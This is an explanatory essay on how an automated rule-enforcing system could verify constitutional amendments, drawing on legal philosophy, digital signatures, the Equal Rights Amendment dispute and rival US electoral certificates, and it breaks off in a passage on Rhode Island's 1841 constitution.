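# How an automated enforcer could verify that a legitimate amendment occurred

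## What the enforcer must establish, and why it cannot see it directly

An automated enforcer is a computer system that applies a set of founding rules, such as a constitution, and has to change its behaviour when the people entitled to amend those rules do so. No country is run by one, but judges, clerks and printers in every country do a similar job by hand. They settle which text is the law today, mostly from documents about votes they did not attend. A machine in their place would have to infer from files, messages and perhaps video whether a legislature had voted, whether the voters had agreed, and whether the rules it applies had therefore changed.

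Programmers know the general form of this difficulty as the oracle problem. A program can check its inputs for consistency, but it cannot directly check whether they match events in the world. The name comes from blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep in step, where an "oracle" is whoever or whatever reports outside facts to the ledger. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, calls the problem epistemological rather than purely technical. A cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered data in transit, but not that the data was true when it was sent. He argues that AI can filter and compare reports but still depends on inputs it cannot verify.

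### Stored rules and endorsed changes

The difficulty matters more the longer a machine holds to its rules. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make extremely durable institutions possible. If an institution keeps many copies of its goals, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies, and copies in distant places survive any local disaster. AI systems could then do the work now done by people with aims of their own, and well-tested versions could supervise versions that had learned more. If it also had military and economic dominance, such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that this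 is feasible without claiming it is likely, and they are less sure that the AI systems would stay faithful to the goals than that the stored goals would survive.

One of the goals they list as storable is that civilisation's future decisions be democratic. They also think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting. Such an institution has to recognise a vote when one happens. If it misses the vote, it keeps enforcing the text the machine last accepted, even though the rule was meant to keep people in charge. If it accepts a false report of a vote, whoever sent the report gains the power meant for voters.

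The safeguards that make the institution durable do little here. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction protects the storage of data and the running of programs, but doesn't prevent changes that result from processing inputs correctly, so it would faithfully preserve a forged document. For hard decisions, they suggest starting many fresh copies of the original AI, briefing each one differently, and comparing the answers. That would expose a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong, but if every briefing relies on the same false report, the copies will probably agree. Kota (2026) saw a similar problem on a small scale in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, where three language models with identical search results judged whether 1,189 real events had happened. Their weighted vote was right 83.43% of the time, only a point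 better than the best model alone, because they tended to err on the same questions. The models are now dated, so their shared errors matter more here than their score.

A supervisor that has only the original rules cannot tell an enforcer that has obeyed a genuine amendment from one that has drifted from the rules. The supervisor therefore needs the evidence of the amendment as much as the enforcer does, or it will restore the old rules.

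### A fact that depends on rules

"The voters ratified the amendment" states what the philosopher John Searle calls an institutional fact. Unlike the fact that a bridge fell down, it holds only because people collectively accept that some thing or act has a certain status. Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* gives the general form of such facts as "X counts as Y in context C", and shows that the formula can be applied repeatedly, with the Y at one level becoming part of the X at the next. Certain noises count as a sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. An amendment is built up in the same way. A raised arm counts as a vote, enough votes count as adoption by the legislature, enough ballots count as approval by the people, and adoption and approval together count as a change to the constitution.

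A camera can record the raised arm, but not that the man raising it was a member of the legislature or that the session was lawfully open. Both belong to the context C, and each is a further institutional fact with its own history.

Searle also separates assertions, which are supposed to match the world and can be false, from declarations, which make something so by representing it as so. For example, the chair of a meeting adjourns it by saying "The meeting is adjourned". The documents an enforcer receives will contain both. A clerk who writes that 104 members voted in favour is making an assertion that may be wrong, but a head of state who promulgates an amendment may be performing one of the acts that bring it into force.

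The record of an amendment may be the amendment itself or only evidence of it, depending on the amendment rule. Barry Smith raised a similar issue about money in an exchange with Searle about *The Construction of Social Reality*. He objected that a blip on a computer disk represents money, and that Searle had confused the record of a thing with the thing. In his own essay, Searle treats bank money as having no physical existence apart from its representation, so changing the record changes the balance. If an amendment rule treats an official's certificate (a signed statement that the vote took place, with its result) as mere evidence, a false certificate changes nothing in law. If the rule requires signature or publication, there is no amendment until someone takes that step. Some legal systems also make a certificate conclusive, forbidding later decision-makers to question its accuracy,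 so a false certificate has nearly the same effect as a true one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the rules used for this sorting in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules of change specify who may alter the law and how, while the rule of recognition specifies the features that mark a rule as part of the system. The two are closely linked, but the rule of recognition need not include every detail of the procedure. Hart notes that officials usually accept a certificate or an official copy as sufficient proof of enactment. Human officials therefore rarely solve the oracle problem either, and instead follow a rule about when they can stop inquiring.

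The question of what makes each rule valid does eventually stop. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter, Hart gives the example of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. The by-law is valid because a ministerial order allowed it, the order is valid because of a statute, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that last rule valid. It exists only in the practice of the courts, officials and private persons who use it to identify the law, so Hart calls its existence "a matter of fact".

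A machine can store a constitution's amendment clause exactly and still be unable to tell from the text whether officials use it. Hart mentions the White Russian who went on claiming property under the law of the Tsars after the revolution. An enforcer could end up in his position, except that it might have the power to enforce its claims. An enforcer designed instead to follow whatever rules people currently obey would accept a coup as soon as it succeeded. Hart compares an observer who records only regularities of conduct to someone who watches a traffic signal and learns that cars tend to stop at red. Such an observer can predict the traffic well and still miss that the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop. Similarly, an enforcer that only watched people comply with an amendment could not tell whether they accepted it or were afraid to disobey.

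### One amendment, from the chamber to the machine

An imaginary country has a legislature of 150 members. Under its constitution, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members (100) and then a majority in a referendum. A proposed amendment would lengthen the president's term from five years to seven.

Even good video of 104 people raising their hands to vote cannot show whether the vote was legitimate. Some of them may not be members, or the leadership may have moved the session to another building and told only its allies. Members may have been coerced, with armed men at the doors or a brother in prison. Opponents may be missing because the police arrested them the night before.

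Tellers then count the votes, and they can lie or honestly apply the wrong rule. For example, if 140 members attend and 96 vote yes, the proposal has the support of more than two-thirds of those present but is four votes short of the 100 the constitution requires. A clerk enters the total and the names in the journal, but someone can later alter the page or its date. If the legislature keeps the journal closed, no member can check whether the clerk recorded her vote correctly.

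The referendum raises the same problems at thousands of polling stations. Officials can stuff ballot boxes, employers can threaten their workers, and the central office can change figures while adding them up. It can also publish only the national total, so that nobody outside can check the sum.

Next an officer signs the certificate. Someone can forge her signature or threaten her into signing. She may sign in good faith when the totals she received were already false. Or she may refuse to certify a vote that really took place, leaving an honest result without a certificate.

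The last step is transmission, where whoever controls the line to the enforcer can substitute another document, resend an old one, add a rival certificate or block everything. Blocking is hard to notice because the enforcer also receives nothing when nobody has amended anything.

Every official in this sequence relies on the one before, so a false count in the chamber can lead to a certificate with no visible flaws. The enforcer can guard against this by checking several steps separately, using the members' own published votes, the result sheets from each polling station, and observers' reports. This works only to the extent that the sources are independent, since ten documents from one ministry may be no better evidence than one.

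### Authenticity, procedure, consent

The enforcer must establish three things. The first is authenticity, meaning that the record comes from the body it names and nobody has altered it. The second is procedural validity, meaning that the people entitled to act performed the acts the amendment rule requires, in the required form and time. The third is free consent, meaning that those who voted could have voted otherwise without punishment and that their votes decided the result.

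A record can pass one test and fail another. If the clerk certifies the 96 votes as sufficient in good faith but wrongly, the certificate is authentic but the adoption is invalid. If 104 members vote yes with proper notice and a correct count, but police had threatened ten of them at home, the certificate is authentic and the procedure may be faultless on paper, unless the constitution voids votes given under threat. Yet the proposal would have failed without those ten votes. In a third case, the legislature and voters approve freely, but the certifying officer refuses to sign and an aide forges her name. An enforcer that detects the forgery would be wrong to conclude that the amendment is invalid if the constitution treats the certificate only as evidence of adoption.

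A machine can test authenticity largely from the document itself. To check procedure, it needs the amendment rule and many other records. Consent leaves the least evidence, because the journal entry for a vote is the same whether the member was willing or frightened.

### What a digital signature proves

Digital signatures help establish authenticity. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the usual method. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, the digest, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same digest. The signer has two matching keys. She keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone can check the signature with her public key.

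In a toy version, the digest of a word is the remainder when the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet is divided by 33. The letters of REJECTED add up to 70, so its digest is 4. The clerk's private key is 7. To sign the word, she raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature, which she sends with the word. Her public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, so the enforcer raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest of the word it received.

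Suppose someone intercepts the message and changes REJECTED to RATIFIED. The letters now add up to 72 and the digest becomes 6, but the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger would have to send 30 as the signature, and he needs the private key to compute that. He can work out the key here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, but real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long. This example's hash function also gives anagrams the same digest, which real ones do not.

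A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not who that person was. NIST observes that anyone can make a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The enforcer therefore needs further evidence that the key belongs to the officer. This is usually a signed statement from an authority, whose own key also needs vouching for. Much like Hart's chain of by-laws and statutes, this chain ends in something accepted without further proof, in this case a public key called a trust anchor.

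The check also cannot distinguish the officer from a thief who copied her key, or a willing signature from one given under threat. Most importantly, it does not make the totals true. Caldarelli discusses university diplomas, where a signature solves most of the practical problem because the idea of a renowned university issuing a false diploma is laughable. A government that wants a longer term for its president, however, has a motive to falsify the totals. Signatures on the documents that arrive also cannot reveal that someone withheld another document.

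Signature algorithms can also become insecure over time. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and its *Digital Signatures* overview records that the US Secretary of Commerce approved two standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. An enforcer built to last for centuries would have to replace its own test of authenticity, probably many times, and each replacement would give a forger another message to fake.

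### False acceptance and false rejection

An enforcer can make two errors. A false acceptance is obeying an amendment that was forged, broke the amendment rule, or was approved under coercion. A false rejection is refusing an amendment that the right people made validly and freely. In the imaginary country, a false acceptance gives the president two years in office that nobody lawfully granted, and a false rejection removes a president after five years who is entitled to seven. Requiring more evidence generally makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common, so how much to require depends on how likely and how harmful each error is in the given case.

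Present-day AI systems already face a small version of this choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If unverified text in a user's message purports to come from Anthropic or from the business that deployed the model, Claude should be wary of giving it more trust than it would give the user. Claude can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. For example, Claude would grant a request not to curse even if it came from the user, so it hardly matters who sent it.

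That rule works because one of the two possible mistakes does almost no harm. This is seldom true of constitutional amendments. If a legitimate amendment shortens the presidential term or gives more people the vote, an enforcer that waits for better proof is unlawfully keeping a president in office or citizens from voting. Waiting looks prudent when an amendment lengthens the term, because that kind of change invites suspicion.

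## The Equal Rights Amendment: 38 ratifications and no certificate

The Archivist of the United States already does by hand much of what an automated enforcer would have to do. The Archivist receives the states' notices of ratification, counts them, and certifies that the Constitution has changed. By January 2020, 38 states, the number the Constitution requires, had voted to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would bar the federal government and the states from denying equal rights on account of sex. No Archivist has certified the amendment, and people still dispute whether it is law, although neither side's case depends on a notice being forged.

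### What the Archivist checks

Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, which becomes valid when three-fourths of the states ratify it. Congress chooses whether state legislatures or special conventions do the ratifying. Article V includes no procedure for determining whether enough states have ratified. Judge Robert Wilkins described the early confusion in *State of Illinois and State of Nevada, Appellants v. David Ferriero*, a 2023 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1797 Congress asked the President to find out whether several states had ratified the Eleventh Amendment, two years after enough states had ratified it. Congress made the Secretary of State responsible for certifying amendments in 1818, and the job passed to the Archivist in 1984.

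Under the current statute, 1 U.S.C. 106b, the Archivist must publish an amendment at once when the National Archives receives official notice that the states have adopted it as the Constitution requires. The Archivist must include a certificate that lists the ratifying states and declares the amendment valid. The National Archives' *Amendments to Constitution* page reproduces the statute in full.

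According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, each state sends an original or certified copy of its act. Staff check the copy for "facial legal sufficiency", meaning that it looks in order, and for an authenticating signature. Once they have 38 documents that pass, they draft the certificate. The Archivist makes no substantive judgement about whether a state's act was valid, but the certification that the documents are facially sufficient is "final and conclusive".

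The Archivist checks that each state's ratification notice is authentic, accepts the state's claim that it followed procedure, and does not check whether it consented freely. In *Colby* (1920), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the certifying officer had no authority to investigate whether the notices were true. A computer program could do most of the Archivist's checks today.

### Conclusive certificates and the journal rule

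Such a limited check can settle so much because American courts decided long ago not to examine the evidence behind it. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that the Tariff Act of 1890 was void because the copy the President signed lacked a section on tobacco that, according to the journals of Congress, both houses had passed. The Supreme Court refused to compare the two records. It held that once the presiding officers of both houses had signed the final copy and the President had approved it, courts had to accept it as what Congress had passed. The justices considered the objection that dishonest presiding officers could let a bill become law without Congress passing it, but thought the danger too remote to matter.

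Thirty years later the Court applied the same rule to amendments. Voters in Maryland sued to strike two women from Baltimore's register. They argued that the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, was invalid, partly because Tennessee and West Virginia had broken their own legislative rules when they ratified it. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), Justice Brandeis held that the states' authenticated notices were conclusive on the Secretary of State, and that his proclamation was conclusive on the courts.

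That ruling has a limit that matters for the ERA. Brandeis first decided for himself that the amending power covered women's suffrage and that state constitutions could not stop legislatures from ratifying. He treated the legislatures' notices as final proof that they had ratified properly only after settling those legal questions. On this reading, a conclusive certificate settles questions of fact about procedure, but courts still decide what the law requires.

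Some states instead let their courts consult the legislative journal and strike down one of their own statutes if, for example, the journal shows too few votes. Kentucky's highest court took a middle course in 1980. It presumes that the signed bill is valid but lets a challenger overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence.

Treating the certificate as conclusive protects laws from careless or altered journals, prevents lawsuits over old laws, and keeps judges out of a legislature's internal business. Letting courts consult the journal guards against presiding officers who certify something that never passed. In the imaginary country of the previous section, a clerk certified 96 votes as enough when the constitution required 100. Under *Field* a court would have to accept her certificate, but a court that could read the journal would see that the proposal had failed. An enforcer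 that relies on conclusive certificates has only one signature to verify, but an attacker then has only one person to bribe or threaten. Checking the journal as well adds less protection when the same leaders control both documents.

### How the count reached 38

Congress proposed the ERA on 22 March 1972. Under its resolution, the amendment would be valid when three-fourths of the states ratified it "within seven years from the date of its submission". The deadline was in the resolution's opening clause, outside the text that would enter the Constitution. Six states ratified within two days and thirty had done so by the end of 1973, but the count stopped at 35 in 1977.

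By then some legislatures had voted to withdraw their ratifications. Nebraska did so on 15 March 1973, by 31 votes to 17, according to History Nebraska's *Nebraska's On-Again Off-Again Relationship with the Equal Rights Amendment*. Tennessee followed in 1974, Idaho in 1977 and Kentucky in 1978. GovInfo's *Mode of Amendment*, the chapter on Article V in the official commentary on the Constitution, adds that Kentucky's acting governor vetoed the withdrawal, and that the state sent both the resolution and the veto to Washington.

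In October 1978 Congress moved the deadline to 30 June 1982. It did so by simple majorities, as Foley (2023) stressed in Senate testimony against the amendment. South Dakota's legislature objected and resolved on 1 March 1979 that its ratification would lapse unless 38 states had ratified by the original date. No state ratified during the extension.

In a case Idaho brought, federal judge Marion Callister ruled on 23 December 1981 that Congress could not extend the deadline and that a state could withdraw its ratification while the ratification period was open (House Judiciary Committee, 2019). The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it as moot after the extended deadline passed.

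The ERA seemed to have failed until 1992, when the states finished ratifying an amendment that Congress had proposed in 1789. Marshall (2026), in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*, traces a "three-state strategy" to that event. Supporters reasoned that if 203 years was not too long, the ERA's 35 earlier ratifications might still be valid and three more would bring the total to the required 38. Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia on 27 January 2020.

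The Archives changed its position during this period. In 2012 the Archivist, David Ferriero, wrote to a member of Congress that the Archives publishes an amendment once it receives at least 38 ratifications and does not accept later withdrawals. Murphy (2026), in *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants Equal Means Equal/Heroica Foundation, and Jacqueline Fenore*, reads the letter as a commitment to publish regardless of any deadline, although the sentence she quotes does not mention deadlines. When Virginia was about to vote on ratification, Alabama and other states sued to stop certification, and Ferriero asked the Justice Department what to do.

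On 6 January 2020, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2020), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the amendment had expired, that the Archivist could not certify it, and that Congress could not revive it. Two days later, in its *NARA Press Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment* (2020), the National Archives described the Archivist's role as "ministerial", meaning that it involves no discretion, and promised to follow the opinion unless a final court order directed otherwise. To end the Alabama suit, Ferriero also agreed to give the objecting states 45 days' notice before any certification. This was a kind of contest window, a fixed delay in which opponents can challenge a change before it takes effect. In January 2022 the Office of Legal Counsel issued a second opinion, *Effect of 2020 OLC Opinion on Possible Congressional Action* (2022), explaining that the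 first did not prevent Congress or the courts from reaching their own conclusions.

Illinois and Nevada meanwhile sued to make Ferriero certify the amendment. They asked for mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a plain duty. Courts grant it only when the right to it is "clear and indisputable". The states relied on the 1920 ruling that the certifying officer may not investigate the notices. In February 2023 the D.C. Circuit replied that reading the date printed on a notice is not an investigation, and that the statute could reasonably allow the Archivist to compare that date with the deadline. The states lost because they had not shown that the deadline was indisputably void, so the judges did not have to decide whether it was valid.

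In December 2024 House Democrats urged President Biden to order certification of the ERA. The new Archivist and her deputy refused to certify it. Their *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* (Shogan and Bosanko, 2024) said that district and circuit courts had affirmed the deadline's validity, which overstates what the D.C. Circuit had held. On 17 January 2025 Biden announced that the ERA had "cleared all necessary hurdles" to become the Twenty-eighth Amendment. He did not ask the Archivist to certify it, as *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment* (Bomboy, 2026) points out, and a President has no constitutional role in amendments anyway. An enforcer monitoring official channels that winter would have received two contradictory, authentic statements, one from the head of state and one from the officer in charge of verification.

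Courts have since ruled against the amendment. Vikram Valame, who said he had lost an internship because he had not registered for the military draft, argued that the ERA made male-only registration unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected his claim on 4 November 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 22 June 2026, according to its docket for *Vikram Valame, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump* (2026). The denial sets no precedent.

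The advocacy group Equal Means Equal brought a similar case in Boston with a young woman whom the draft agency had refused to register. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*, Judge William Young dismissed the ERA claim at a hearing on 24 March 2026 and the rest of the case on 21 April. The plaintiffs appealed to the First Circuit and filed their opening brief on 3 August. Six days later, 49 organisations filed a brief supporting them.

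### Four ways to count the same documents

Two legal questions determine how many of the 38 ratifications count: whether Congress's deadline binds the states, and whether a state can withdraw its ratification.

| | Withdrawals have no effect | All five withdrawals count |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline does not bind** | 38 | 33 |
| **Deadline binds** | 35 | 30 |

Supporters have to win on both questions, and they need all 38 ratifications to count. If only Nebraska's withdrawal is valid, the count is 37 and the amendment fails. Disputes over individual withdrawals therefore matter less than they seem to. If Kentucky's veto cancelled its withdrawal and South Dakota's resolution was only a protest about the deadline, the upper right-hand figure would rise to 35, still too few. If those two withdrawals stood and North Dakota's were counted as well, the figure would fall to 32. North Dakota's legislature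 resolved in 2021 that its ratification had lapsed in 1979, as Zonta USA (2026) notes. Choosing the 1979 or the 1982 deadline doesn't change the count, because no state ratified between them.

An enforcer could verify every signature and date in the file and still not know which cell of the table it was in.

### Does the deadline bind?

Supporters note that Article V lets Congress choose the "Mode of Ratification" and names only two modes, legislatures and conventions. They argue that a mode is a way of ratifying and doesn't include a deadline. The drafters also knew how to write a time limit, since they gave the President ten days to sign or veto a bill. The D.C. Circuit conceded that this reading had some force. Valame (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, also argues that Article V lets the states demand a convention to propose amendments Congress doesn't want, and that if deadlines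 were part of the mode, Congress could defeat those amendments by giving the states almost no time to ratify them.

Opponents rely on *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921). A prisoner held under the Prohibition laws argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because Congress had put a seven-year limit in it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, finding that Congress's power to choose the mode of ratification implied a power to settle details such as a reasonable deadline. It described proposal and ratification as steps in a single endeavour, and thought that enough states should approve an amendment at about the same time to reflect the will of the people. The states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in little over a year, so supporters of the ERA dismiss the passage on deadlines as dictum, a remark the Court did not need for its decision. But the prisoner was challenging the deadline itself,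 and the Court later described its remarks on the subject as carefully considered.

Supporters also argue that the ERA's deadline is invalid because Congress put it in the opening clause and the states ratified only the text, but this argument looks weaker. As Illinois and Nevada admitted in court, Congress has used the opening clause of every amendment it has proposed to choose between ratification by state legislatures and by conventions. If nothing in that clause can bind, none of those choices had any effect either.

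Supporters of the ERA have a stronger argument in the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election. Congress proposed it in 1789. In *Dillon* the Court used the unratified proposals of that year as its example of amendments that could no longer be pending, and called the contrary view "quite untenable". But the Archivist certified this one in May 1992, and both houses of Congress accepted it. That year the Office of Legal Counsel criticised *Dillon* in a memorandum and recommended "a clear rule that is capable of mechanical application", under which an amendment is law when three-fourths of the states have approved it. An engineer designing an enforcer would probably choose the same rule. However, Congress set no deadline in 1789. The 1992 precedent is good evidence that a proposal does not expire through age alone, but according to GovInfo's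 commentary, it does not suggest that Congress lacks the power to set a limit.

Others accept the deadline but think Congress can still lift it. *The OLC on the ERA* (Balkinization, 2020) agreed with the Justice Department that the Archivist could not certify the amendment independently, but disagreed that the states must start again. The deadline's position outside the amendment's text helps supporters here. If it had been in the text, the states would have ratified it too, and Congress could not have changed it. Opponents of the 1978 extension argued that the states had ratified the amendment and its deadline together, relying on a promise that their consent would expire after seven years.

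### Can a state withdraw?

Article V provides for ratifying an amendment but not for withdrawing a ratification. Supporters infer that a legislature which has ratified has used up its power. They cite James Madison, who wrote during New York's debate over the original Constitution that a state had to adopt it "in toto and for ever". Murphy adds that a ratifying convention disbands after it votes, so it cannot change its mind, and that the drafters are unlikely to have let legislatures alone do so without saying it. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 601* (2024) agrees with the supporters on both withdrawals and deadlines.

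But Madison was objecting to conditional ratification, which is different from ratifying and later rescinding. Past practice also lets a state that has rejected an amendment ratify it later, so anyone who treats ratification as final must explain why rejection is not. And if *Dillon* is right that ratifications should reflect agreement at roughly the same time, it is strange to count states that are trying to rescind while others are still ratifying.

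Supporters can reject that part of *Dillon*, and they more or less have to in order to get past the deadline. But if there is also no way for states to withdraw, ratifications can only accumulate. An amendment then passes once 38 legislatures have each approved it at some point in history, even if 38 never favoured it at the same time.

Their best precedent is the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. Ohio and New Jersey ratified it and then withdrew their ratifications. In July 1868 the Secretary of State, William Seward, counted 29 ratifications including those two, one more than the amendment needed. He doubted that the withdrawals were effective but did not think it was for him to decide, so he proclaimed the amendment valid if the withdrawals were ineffective. The next day Congress declared it adopted and listed both states as having ratified, and Seward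 issued a second proclamation without the condition. An automated enforcer could follow his first proclamation by reporting the count, identifying the legal question on which the result depends, and leaving that question to someone else.

Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina had rejected the Fourteenth Amendment. They ratified it only after Congress had reconstituted their governments under an 1867 act that made ratification a condition of regaining their seats in Congress. An enforcer that tested for free consent would have more reason to reject those three ratifications than Ohio's or New Jersey's.

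### Who has the last word?

Congress settled the matter in 1868, and *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) suggests that it should do so again. Kansas had first rejected an amendment on child labour, then ratified it thirteen years after Congress proposed it, with the lieutenant governor casting the deciding vote. State senators sued, and the Supreme Court let the ratification stand. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the effect of an earlier rejection or an attempted withdrawal was a political question for Congress. But the justices wrote four opinions, and none had more than four votes.

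In its 1992 memorandum the Office of Legal Counsel called Hughes's remarks dictum and the events of 1868 an "aberration". It argued that Congress has no role after choosing the mode of ratification, and that the Archivist should do the counting and take legal questions to the Attorney General. As GovInfo's commentary objects, this is hard to reconcile with a ministerial role, because an official who asks whether a ratification is valid is doing more than counting. The Independence Institute's *The D.C. Circuit's Convoluted Opinion on the "Equal Rights Amendment"* takes a third view, that no statute can give an official the final say and that the courts decide.

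An enforcer would need a rule for whose answer to follow before it could use the table. The choice makes little practical difference for now, because the Justice Department, the Archivist and the Ninth Circuit have all treated the deadline as binding, and Congress has not lifted it. H. L. A. Hart located the rule of recognition in the practice of officials, and by that practice the ERA is not part of the Constitution today.

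The missing certificate is a poor reason for that conclusion. In *Dillon* the Court held that the Eighteenth Amendment took effect when the last necessary state ratified it, not when the Secretary later proclaimed it, so the certificate is evidence of a change that has already happened. Yet the Ninth Circuit cited the lack of certification, along with the deadline, in rejecting Valame's claim. If that reason were enough alone, an Archivist could block any amendment by doing nothing. The ERA's text delays its effect until two years after ratification. If supporters are right on both questions of law, it has therefore bound every American government since 27 January 2022, and officials have been falsely rejecting it ever since.

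## Rival certificates and rival governments

In the ERA dispute, nobody doubted which legislature spoke for Nebraska or which officer counted its notice. But an enforcer may also receive two certificates with opposite results, each from someone who claims the right to sign. If both signers accept the same judge, the enforcer can wait for that judge's decision. American presidential elections have produced rival certificates several times, and each time Congress could choose between them. But rival governments usually have their own courts, so the enforcer would take a side by asking either court for a ruling.

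### Rival returns before Congress

To elect a US president, each state appoints electors, who vote in December, and Congress counts their votes in January. In 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden had 184 undisputed electoral votes, one short of a majority, and the Republican Rutherford Hayes had 165. The other 20 were disputed because Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon all sent in rival returns. Florida's Republican governor certified the Republican electors, the state's attorney general certified the Democrats, and a new Democratic governor certified the Democrats again the following January. In Louisiana two men claimed to be governor, and each certified his own party's electors.

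No law specified how Congress should choose, and each party controlled one house. Congress therefore created a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices, whose decisions would stand unless both houses rejected them. The commission gave all 20 votes to Hayes, by eight to seven. In the Florida case the majority accepted the governor's certificate and refused to consider evidence that the state's canvassers had miscounted. In Oregon it rejected a governor's certificate for a Democratic elector, because state law assigned the count to the secretary of state. The two rulings are consistent if the test is which official was responsible for the count under state law, but both helped Hayes. Ten years later, the Electoral Count Act of 1887 provided that if the houses disagreed about rival returns, Congress would count the one the governor had certified.

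Hawaii's rival certificates of 1960 caused much less trouble, partly because its three electoral votes could not change the national result. The first count put Richard Nixon ahead by 141 votes, and the acting governor certified the Republican electors. A recount was still under way on 19 December, when the electors had to vote, so the Democratic electors also met and voted for John F. Kennedy. On 30 December a state court ruled that Kennedy had won by 115 votes. The governor signed a new certificate. Nixon, who was presiding over the count in Congress as Vice President, proposed accepting the Democrats' votes, and nobody objected.

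Lawyers working for Donald Trump cited Hawaii as a precedent in 2020. On 14 December, groups of Republicans signed certificates as Trump's electors in seven states that Joe Biden had won: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The Pennsylvania and New Mexico groups added that their votes should count only if they turned out to be the lawful electors. No governor or court certified any of the groups, so an enforcer that knew who issues certificates in each state could have rejected them at once. The plan depended less on passing off the documents as genuine than on having Vice President Mike Pence decide which votes counted. Trump wanted him to refuse the certified votes, and Pence answered that he had no such power.

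### One certificate from each state

The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 settles in advance who signs a state's certificate, who can correct it and who decides. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), the governor issues the certificate unless state law in force on election day expressly gives the job to another executive officer. The certificate is due at least six days before the electors meet, so the deadline in 2024 was 11 December for a meeting on 17 December. It lists the electors and the vote totals, and it must bear the state seal and at least one security feature chosen by the state.

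The governor sends the certificate to the Archivist and gives six more originals to the electors, who attach one to each of six signed records of their votes. One record goes to the Vice President, two to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist and one to a local federal judge. If nothing has reached Washington by the fourth Wednesday in December, the Vice President must ask the state for its copy and send a messenger to get the judge's copy. A blocked message is easy to notice because the recipient knows that one is due and knows who holds the copies. Amendments have no fixed schedule, so an enforcer could treat silence as suspicious only if it had advance notice of a vote.

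A candidate who thinks the governor certified the wrong electors can bring a federal claim before three judges, two from the regional court of appeals and one from the district court. They must hear it quickly, and the Supreme Court can review their judgment directly, so that a final order can come by the day before the electors meet. Other lawsuits in state or federal court remain possible. If any court orders a new or revised certificate before the electors meet, that certificate replaces the governor's. Congress must then treat whichever certificate stands as conclusive.

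In January the Vice President opens the envelopes but has no power to resolve disputes about them. An objection needs the signatures of one-fifth of each house, which is 20 senators and 87 representatives when every seat is filled. The only permitted grounds are that the electors were not lawfully certified or that an elector's vote was irregular, and the objection fails unless both houses sustain it. Under the 1887 law, one member of each house could force a debate. In January 2021, six senators voted to reject Arizona's electors and seven voted to reject Pennsylvania's, too few to raise an objection today.

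These deadlines would probably have produced the wrong result in Hawaii. The state court ruled eleven days after the electors voted, which is too late to replace the first certificate under the 2022 Act. Congress would have had to treat Nixon's certificate as conclusive unless both houses sustained an objection. Even if they had, the Act provides for discarding a state's votes, not for counting the other set.

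### A dishonest governor

Under the Act, a court's ruling decides which electors count if the governor certifies the loser or nobody, according to *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2024), a guide by the National Task Force on Election Crises (NTFEC). The statute's wording is slightly narrower, because it gives effect to a certificate that a court has required, and a governor might refuse to sign one. Federal judges can get around a refusal because their rules of procedure let them appoint someone else to do what a party refuses to do, with the same legal effect.

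A dishonest governor can still leave only six days for a trial and an appeal by signing on the last permitted day. If the judges do not finish in that time, his certificate reaches Congress as conclusive, and one friendly house is enough to protect it. County officials' falsified totals can get through in the same way if nobody discovers the fraud in time to sue.

Still, a governor acting alone would probably fail, because federal judges can overrule him, and he did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them. The Act works by placing the final decision outside the state whose certificate is in doubt.

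### Rhode Island's two constitutions

In 1841 Rhode Island still used its royal charter of 1663 as a constitution. The charter contained no amendment procedure, and state law restricted the vote mostly to landowners, which excluded more than half of adult white men. Reformers led by Thomas Dorr held a convention without the legislature's permission and in December put a new constitution to a vote of all adult white male citizens. They reported 13,944 votes in favour and 52 against, and calculated that a majority of everyone entitled to take part had approved it.

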